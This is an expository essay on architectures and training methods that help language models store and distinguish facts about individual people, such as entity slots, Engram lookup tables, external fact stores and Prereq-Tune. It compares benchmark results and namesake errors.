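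It is sometimes reasonable to fill a gap in what is known about an individual with what is typical of the kind. The test of defaults with exceptions requires this, since someone who knows only that Shearer is a Hollywood actor can reasonably assume that he lives in California. The mistake is to state that assumption as a known fact. It would be a more serious failure if the model had stored the fact that Shearer is American and wrote "British" anyway, because information about the kind would then have overridden information about the individual. Asking the same model directly where Shearer was born, with web search turned off, would help to tell these failures apart, but Marcus doesn't report trying it.

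## Architectures and training methods for tracking entities

A model that gets Harry Shearer's nationality wrong may never have stored it, or may have stored it but failed to use it. Researchers have addressed the first problem by giving models a separate place to keep facts about individuals, much as Marcus proposed in 2001. They have addressed the second by training models differently. Some of these methods greatly improve answers about little-known people, but most find facts through the wording of a name or question, so they can still confuse people who share a name.

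### One slot for each entity

Févry, Baldini Soares and colleagues (2020), in *Entities as Experts*, gave a transformer a table with one slot for each of a million entities in Wikipedia. Each slot holds 256 numbers, which the model learns from text along with its other weights. Suppose the model has to name the *Doctor Who* villain whom Roger Delgado, Anthony Ainley and Eric Roberts have all played:

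1. The first four layers read the question, and a small classifier marks where each name starts and ends.
2. For "Roger Delgado", the model combines the hidden states at the first and last word pieces of the name into a query, h.
3. It compares h with the slots and blends the 100 that match best, using the formula below.
4. It adds the blend to the hidden state at the start of the name, and eight more layers process the question with this information included.
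5. At the position reserved for the answer, the model forms another query and chooses the entity whose slot matches it best, which is the Master.

blend = Σ αⱼeⱼ, where αⱼ = exp(eⱼ·h) / Σₖ exp(eₖ·h)

Here eⱼ is the content of slot j, and αⱼ is its share of the blend. If Delgado's slot matches the query much better than any other, its share is close to 1 and the model retrieves almost only that slot's content.

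The Master appears only 38 times in the training text. T5, a conventional Google model, answered the same question with "mr. daleks", which Févry and colleagues describe as a made-up name based on a common kind of *Doctor Who* villain. T5 generalized from the kind of villain, whereas the model with slots had a fact about the individual.

The slots belong to entities rather than names because the model learned to use them from Wikipedia links. When an editor links the word "Darwin" to the article on Charles Darwin, training moves the query for that mention toward his slot. A link from "Charles Robert Darwin" to the same article leads to the same slot, while a link from "Darwin" to the article on the Australian city leads to a different one. The design therefore addresses both distinctness and independence from the name. Only 12 percent of the mentions had links, and the model had to choose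 slots for the rest without being told the answer.

The links made a large difference. When filling in hidden names, the model got 56.9 percent of the word pieces right. A version with the same slots but no links to guide their use got 46.9 percent, hardly better than the 45 percent of a model with no slots in its middle layers.

Large trainable memory layers, a more popular design, also have many slots, but the model learns what to store in them. These layers can improve a model's factual accuracy, but the 2020 experiment gives some reason to doubt that the slots will become organized by entity when nothing in training identifies the entities. However, that experiment used a small model trained only on Wikipedia.

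A model with a separate slot for each entity can still retrieve the wrong one. Févry and colleagues checked 100 questions by hand and found at least one wrongly identified entity in 13 of them. Accuracy on those 13 was much lower. One question asked which early aviator flew a plane called Jason. The model linked "Jason" to the hero of Greek mythology and answered Icarus, who flew in a Greek myth, instead of Amy Johnson.

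The model also can't add a slot for a new entity without further training, and it did much worse on entities that appeared fewer than 100 times. Each slot mixes everything the model has learned about an entity into one set of numbers, so nobody can simply find Darwin's birthplace in his slot and change it. Edits to ordinary models ran into the same limitation. Changing one person without affecting others should be easier, but Févry and colleagues did not test this.

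### Slots for strings of words

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has put a different kind of lookup table into its models. The table, called Engram in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), is meant to reduce repetitive computation in a model's early layers. When an ordinary model processes the last word of "Diana, Princess of Wales", its first layers represent the country, the next few represent the royal title, and Diana is represented only at about the sixth layer. A table could supply some of this information at once.

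Engram takes the last two and the last three word pieces at each point in the text, ignoring differences such as capital letters. A hash function, which is a fixed formula for turning a string into a row number, then determines which rows of the table to read. The model combines the rows into a vector and calculates how much of it to use:

gate = σ(h·k / √d)

Here h is the current hidden state, k is a vector computed from the retrieved rows, and d is the number of entries in each. Both vectors are rescaled first, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The gate is close to 1 when the retrieved information fits the text so far, and close to 0 when the two conflict, so that conflicting information has little effect on the model.

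These slots belong to strings of words, so the design fails the test of independence from the name. "Prince" and "Prince Roger Nelson" lead to different rows, and two men called John Williams lead to the same ones. Each lookup covers at most three word pieces, so "Princess of Wales" leads to the same rows whichever holder of the title is meant. Unrelated strings can also share a row, which *TF-Engram* (2026) criticizes because it mixes their information. Engram reduces this problem by looking up each string with eight different hash functions.

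The gate could help with namesakes when only one of them is famous. If a story describes a plumber called Michael Jordan, the gate can close and keep the basketball player's details out. But it can't replace one John Williams with the other, because it only scales the retrieved vector. Cheng and colleagues point out that hidden states in early layers contain little context for the gate to use. They put one Engram module in the second layer, where it saves the model the most work, and another in the fifteenth, where the hidden states contain more context.

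Two models each had 26.7 billion weights and used the same amount of computation per word piece, but only one had Engram, which took up 5.7 billion of its weights. That model scored 50.7 percent on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and the other scored 48.8 percent. On PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, they scored 19.4 and 19.2 percent. The improvement on a set of difficult reasoning problems was much larger, from 50.9 to 55.9 percent, probably because Engram's table left the early layers free for other work.

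When Cheng and colleagues switched Engram off, the model kept only 29 percent of its TriviaQA score but at least 81 percent of its reading comprehension scores. They conclude that Engram had become the main store of facts. Switching it off may exaggerate its role, since the rest of the model had never worked without it. If Engram does hold most of the facts, it has mainly changed where the model stores facts about obscure subjects rather than how many it stores, because it barely improved the PopQA score.

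Engram slows a model only slightly, which helps explain why companies have adopted it. The string determines the row, so a computer can fetch the row from ordinary memory before the model needs it. A table of 100 billion weights slowed a model with eight billion weights by 2.8 percent. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion weights in Engram tables, which look up strings of up to four word pieces. According to *NGM* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses a similar method.

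### Looking facts up outside the model

A model can also store most facts outside its weights. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, trained small models to look up facts in a database while generating text. For example, after the words "Napoleon was born on", the model writes a query with "Napoleon" and "Birth Date". The database returns August 15, 1769, and the model continues the text from there.

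Another language model marked the facts in about three billion word pieces of Wikipedia text, producing 54.6 million entries, each consisting of an entity, a relation and a value. The training loss excluded the values that the database returned. The model therefore had to learn when to query the database and what to look up, but memorizing the answers did not reduce the loss.

Zhao and colleagues tested the models by having them write short biographies and checking each claim. For a model with 382 million weights, 31.9 percent of claims were supported, compared with 14 percent for an ordinary model trained on the same text. Llama 2 7B, which is about 18 times as large, scored 34 percent. When the researchers disconnected the smaller model's database, its score fell to 12.8 percent, so the model had left most of the facts out of its weights.

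Of these designs, this one comes closest to Marcus's separate propositions, and it handles selective updates well. Zhao and colleagues gave a model facts about 200 fictional authors, then deleted the entries for five percent of them. A statistical test could not distinguish its answers about those authors from those of a model that had never learned about them, and its other abilities did not suffer. They did not test correcting a single fact, but that should only require changing one entry, leaving the person's other entries as they were.

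The database can also show that a particular fact is missing, even when the person is well known, because it returns the word "unknown" if no entry is similar enough to the query. This check is more specific than the features that respond to familiar names in Claude and Gemma, because the query contains both a person and a relation. But Zhao and colleagues did not train the model to respond sensibly to "unknown", and on one of their tests they let it guess when the database found nothing.

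The name is again the weak point. A query for the birth date of John Williams matches the entries for both musicians equally well, because the query and both entries contain that name as text. A query that uses an alias matches an entry only if the alias is similar enough to the stored name.

*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed the written query. To look up a fact, the model produces a marker, and the hidden state at that marker serves as the query. The store contains a hidden state for every marked fact in the training text, each paired with the words that stated the fact. The model copies the words paired with the hidden state closest to the query. To make matches meaningful, training moves the hidden state at a fact closer to the hidden state at the end of a question that the fact answers, and away from the states for other questions.

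The change helped most with obscure subjects. Feldman and colleagues tested the models on the 1,399 PopQA questions about subjects whose Wikipedia articles get fewer than 100 views a month. Among models with 360 million weights trained only on Wikipedia, the ordinary model answered 16.2 percent correctly, the design with written queries 26.6 percent, and the new design 46.5 percent.

A hidden state reflects the surrounding text, so in an article about a guitar recital, a query made from it might well be closest to facts about John Williams the guitarist rather than the composer. That would be an advantage over searching by a written name, but nobody seems to have tested it. The training questions always name their subject, so the queries probably depend heavily on names.

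But the new store doesn't keep a record for each individual. Every sentence that gives the guitarist's birthplace adds its own entry, and nothing connects those entries to each other or to the entry for his teacher. Correcting the birthplace would require finding all of them in a store of 240 million entries if it was built from Wikipedia, or 2.2 billion if it was built from Wikipedia and other web pages. A transformer has the same problem on a smaller scale with separate mentions of one person in a text.

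### Retrieval and namesakes

Chatbots that search the web also use external records, but these records are whole documents that people wrote for other readers. The model gets several passages along with the question and must find the answer in them. Feldman and colleagues compared this approach with their own, using four 100-word passages from Wikipedia. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly. The first four rows show models with 360 million weights, trained on the same 90 billion tokens of web text. The last row shows a larger model trained on more than 100 times as much text.

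| Model | General knowledge (TriviaQA) | Obscure subjects (PopQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 18.6 | 18.9 |
| Ordinary model with retrieved passages | 42.5 | 33.9 |
| Model with a store of facts | 36.9 | 50.6 |
| Model with a store of facts and retrieved passages | 48.8 | 51.8 |
| Ordinary model with 1.7 billion weights | 45.1 | 24.0 |

Passages helped more than the store with general knowledge but less with obscure subjects. This may be partly because the search program chose passages by matching words in the question, which works less well when a film has a title like *The Photo*. Retrieval from the store had the same problem when the model was asked who directed *The Photo*, returning the name of a cinematographer and a description of a photography magazine.

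Feldman and colleagues examined 100 of the model's answers about obscure subjects and found 45 errors. In 32 of them, the model searched its store for the right fact but retrieved the wrong text. In 12, it did not search for that fact. It retrieved the right answer and failed to use it only once. When the model was asked who wrote *Rage*, for example, the expected answer was Jonathan Kellerman, but the store returned Bob Woodward, who wrote another book with that title. At least five books are called *Rage*, so the question had no single right answer, but a model that tracked individual entities would have detected the ambiguity and responded with a question about which book was meant.

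Giving a model the right documents doesn't solve this either. In *AmbigDocs*, Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) gave models documents about several people with the same name and asked questions such as where Michael Jordan was educated. The models often gave answers that didn't make clear which person they meant, or combined facts about different people. Newer models are presumably better at this, but the false summary about the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac shows the problem still existed in a widely used product at the end of 2025.

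Anyone building a database of individuals has to solve the same problem before the database is used. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026), a language model writes a one-sentence description of each entity it comes across, compares it with the descriptions of existing entries, and either chooses a match or decides that none fits. Marcus's proposal left this matching step unexplained. A mistake can merge two people into one record or give one person two records, but the decision is visible, so people can check and correct it.

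### Keeping a running record

Other designs are meant to follow entities through a text, whether or not the model has stored anything about them. Mikael Henaff and colleagues introduced an early one, the recurrent entity network, in 2016. It has a fixed number of memory cells, each with a key that identifies an entity and a content that changes. After every sentence, the network decides how much to update each cell:

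gate for cell j = σ(s·hⱼ + s·wⱼ)

Here s represents the sentence, hⱼ is the cell's current content, and wⱼ is its key. A sentence about Mary therefore changes Mary's cell and mostly leaves John's alone. This is the running record that Tang and colleagues looked for in transformers and didn't find, and it corresponds closely to an object file. The network solved a standard set of 20 tasks based on very simple artificial stories. But it has to process sentences one after another, which makes training slow, and someone has to choose the number of cells in advance.

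State-space models, which process text in order while updating a memory of fixed size, are faster to train. In 2024, William Merrill and colleagues showed that the common versions, despite seeming well suited to following changes, are in theory no better than transformers at following long series of swaps. The updates that make training fast are too simple for this. DeltaProduct, a related design from 2025, makes several small updates for each word piece and can follow more complicated shuffles, but it needs more computation. Researchers test such designs mostly on abstract symbols, so the results show that a design can follow changes but may not carry over to people in a story.

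The training text also affects whether a model tracks changes in order. Tang and colleagues mention a 2025 experiment in which small models learned to combine a series of shuffles step by step through their layers. They suspect that their own models didn't do this because the texts always name the object being moved. If so, training on text that forces a model to follow changes might teach it to keep a running record without a new architecture.

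Some computer vision networks represent a scene with several interchangeable slots. In slot attention, a method from 2020, the slots compete to account for different parts of a picture, and each tends to represent one object. No slot is reserved for a particular kind of object, so two identical balls can occupy two slots. This solves the two-horses problem for objects in different places.

PLATO, which Luis Piloto and colleagues presented in 2022, applies a similar idea to video. It learned to predict how objects move, and the researchers then tested it the way psychologists test infants, by comparing its prediction errors on possible events with those on impossible ones, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. The impossible events produced larger errors, and the effect was weaker in networks without separate codes for objects. However, PLATO received outlines showing which parts of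 each image belonged to which object, so its designers had done some of the individuation for it. It also received visual information about where objects were, which a text-only model lacks.

### Changing what the model reads

Several remedies take fewer resources and don't change the architecture. The experiments on invented people suggest that it helps to describe each person in varied ways, and to start training on a smaller group to shorten the stall before the model learns about individuals. But adding many new people later can damage what the model has already learned.

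Reverse training addresses facts that a model can use in only one direction. It presents each passage twice, once normally and once with the word order reversed but names left intact. This trains the model to go from a film to its director as well as from the director to the film. It also doubles the amount of text to process, and the model may still store the fact twice.

All of these methods require the developer to know which sentences are about the same person. In real text, a program that rewrites everything it finds about John Smith into five new biographies may mix facts about a bishop and a plumber who share that name, and the model would then learn the false combination thoroughly.

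Training on code seems to help models follow changes within a text. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* compared several models with versions trained further on code, and the code-trained versions did better on the box task. Further training on mathematics did not consistently help. Programs often assign new values to variables, so keeping track of each variable's current value helps a model predict code. This helps with persistence, but each name refers to only one variable at a time within its part of a program, so code gives little practice in distinguishing entities that share a name.

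### Learning to write without inventing

Fine-tuning can teach a model to make up details, because it includes biographies of people the model has never learned about. Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024), in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, avoid this by teaching the facts first. Their method, Prereq-Tune, uses two small sets of extra weights, which developers can attach to a model and remove again:

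1. They train the first set on facts about invented people, with each fact worded in several ways.
2. They freeze the first set and train the second to write biographies of those people. The model already has every fact that the biographies contain, so it never has to invent one.
3. They remove the first set, and with it the invented people. The second set remains, and the model uses it to write about real people from what it originally learned.

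Liu and colleagues also trained several versions of the first set, each with different facts about the same person. One version provides only the birth year of the invented Avery Linwood, and another provides only her birthplace. In each, the model learns to write a biography containing only the fact that version provides. Because the name is equally familiar in both cases, the model has to learn to check whether it has the particular fact. Claude 3.5 Haiku failed to make this check when it credited Andrej Karpathy with someone else's paper.

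When Llama 3 8B wrote biographies of 183 real people, 32.7 percent of its claims were accurate after ordinary fine-tuning on real biographies, and 45.3 percent were accurate after Prereq-Tune, even though all the people in Prereq-Tune's training data were invented. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same invented people gave only 15.4 percent, as one would expect if it taught the model to make things up.

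Liu and colleagues achieved much of the same gain with a simpler method. When they fine-tuned the model only on real people it already knew about, 41.2 percent of its claims were accurate. Both methods also produced shorter biographies than ordinary fine-tuning, with about 16 claims instead of 21, and shorter biographies tend to be more accurate. More than half of Prereq-Tune's claims were still wrong, but brevity doesn't explain its whole advantage, because it stayed ahead when Liu and colleagues compared biographies of similar length.

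A further experiment shows that the model was using the facts it had stored. Liu and colleagues made two new sets of removable facts about people who had not appeared in training. Mira Telka was an astrophysicist in one set and an architect in the other. The model's answers matched whichever set was attached about 95 percent of the time, but with neither attached, it did no better than a model that had never encountered invented people.

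Prereq-Tune brought smaller improvements when it was used to train a model to say "I don't know." The model mistakenly refused 33.6 percent of questions about facts it knew, compared with 35.5 percent under a method that used real examples. It refused 85.6 percent of questions about facts it didn't know, compared with 85.3 percent under the other method. The model still refused about a third of the questions it could have answered, so it can't tell very well which facts it knows.

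The results also change how to interpret the reward experiment by Kang and colleagues, in which 64 percent of the claims were true. According to Liu and colleagues, that model wrote only 2.7 claims per biography. When they used the same kind of reward with biographies of about 21 claims, accuracy was 33.2 percent, almost the same as after ordinary fine-tuning. The two studies used different models, but the reward probably mainly taught the model to write less. Writing less may be right when the model has little information about a person, but it doesn't improve the model's record of that person.

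### Explicit records or more training

Supporters of explicit records can cite results on obscure subjects. In the comparison by Feldman and colleagues, the ordinary model with 1.7 billion weights did better on general knowledge than the much smaller model with a store, but answered fewer than half as many questions about obscure subjects. Within the same family of ordinary models, an increase from 360 million to 1.7 billion weights raised the PopQA score only from 22.7 to 24 percent. Records are also easier to correct and delete, as the experiment with invented authors showed, which matters to someone like Arve Hjalmar Holmen who wants a chatbot to stop repeating a false story.

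Ordinary models have sometimes outperformed models that were given a table or database. In 2020, Entities as Experts, which has a table of a million slots, scored 43.2 percent on TriviaQA, slightly above the 42.3 percent scored by a version of T5 with 30 times as many weights. But extra training on filling in names and dates from Wikipedia raised T5's score to 53.3 percent, so the change in training helped more than the table. Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary model, also wrote more accurate biographies than the best of the models that Zhao and colleagues connected to a database.

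Ordinary models probably have enough space to store facts about individual people. *KARLA* (2026) cites Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate that a model can store at most about two bits of knowledge per weight. Choosing one birthplace out of 200 takes 7.6 bits, so a model with a billion weights could store some 260 million birthplaces if it stored nothing else and needed no space for the names. The leading models are far larger. The greater difficulty is that most people appear too few times in training text for the model to learn about them, whereas an external store needs only one mention.

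More training text can't help with people whom the text hardly mentions, and a store helps only if the model retrieves the right person's record. The published comparisons measure knowledge of rarely mentioned people much better than they measure retrieval of the right record, because they count correct answers to questions that mostly have one clear subject. I'd trust the case for records more if somebody trained otherwise identical models with entity slots, word-string tables and an external store, then tested them on obscure people who share both a name and a profession. Entity slots should have the advantage on that test, but the designs that companies have adopted use word strings, because those take little compute to look up and don't require anyone to label which John Williams a sentence is about.
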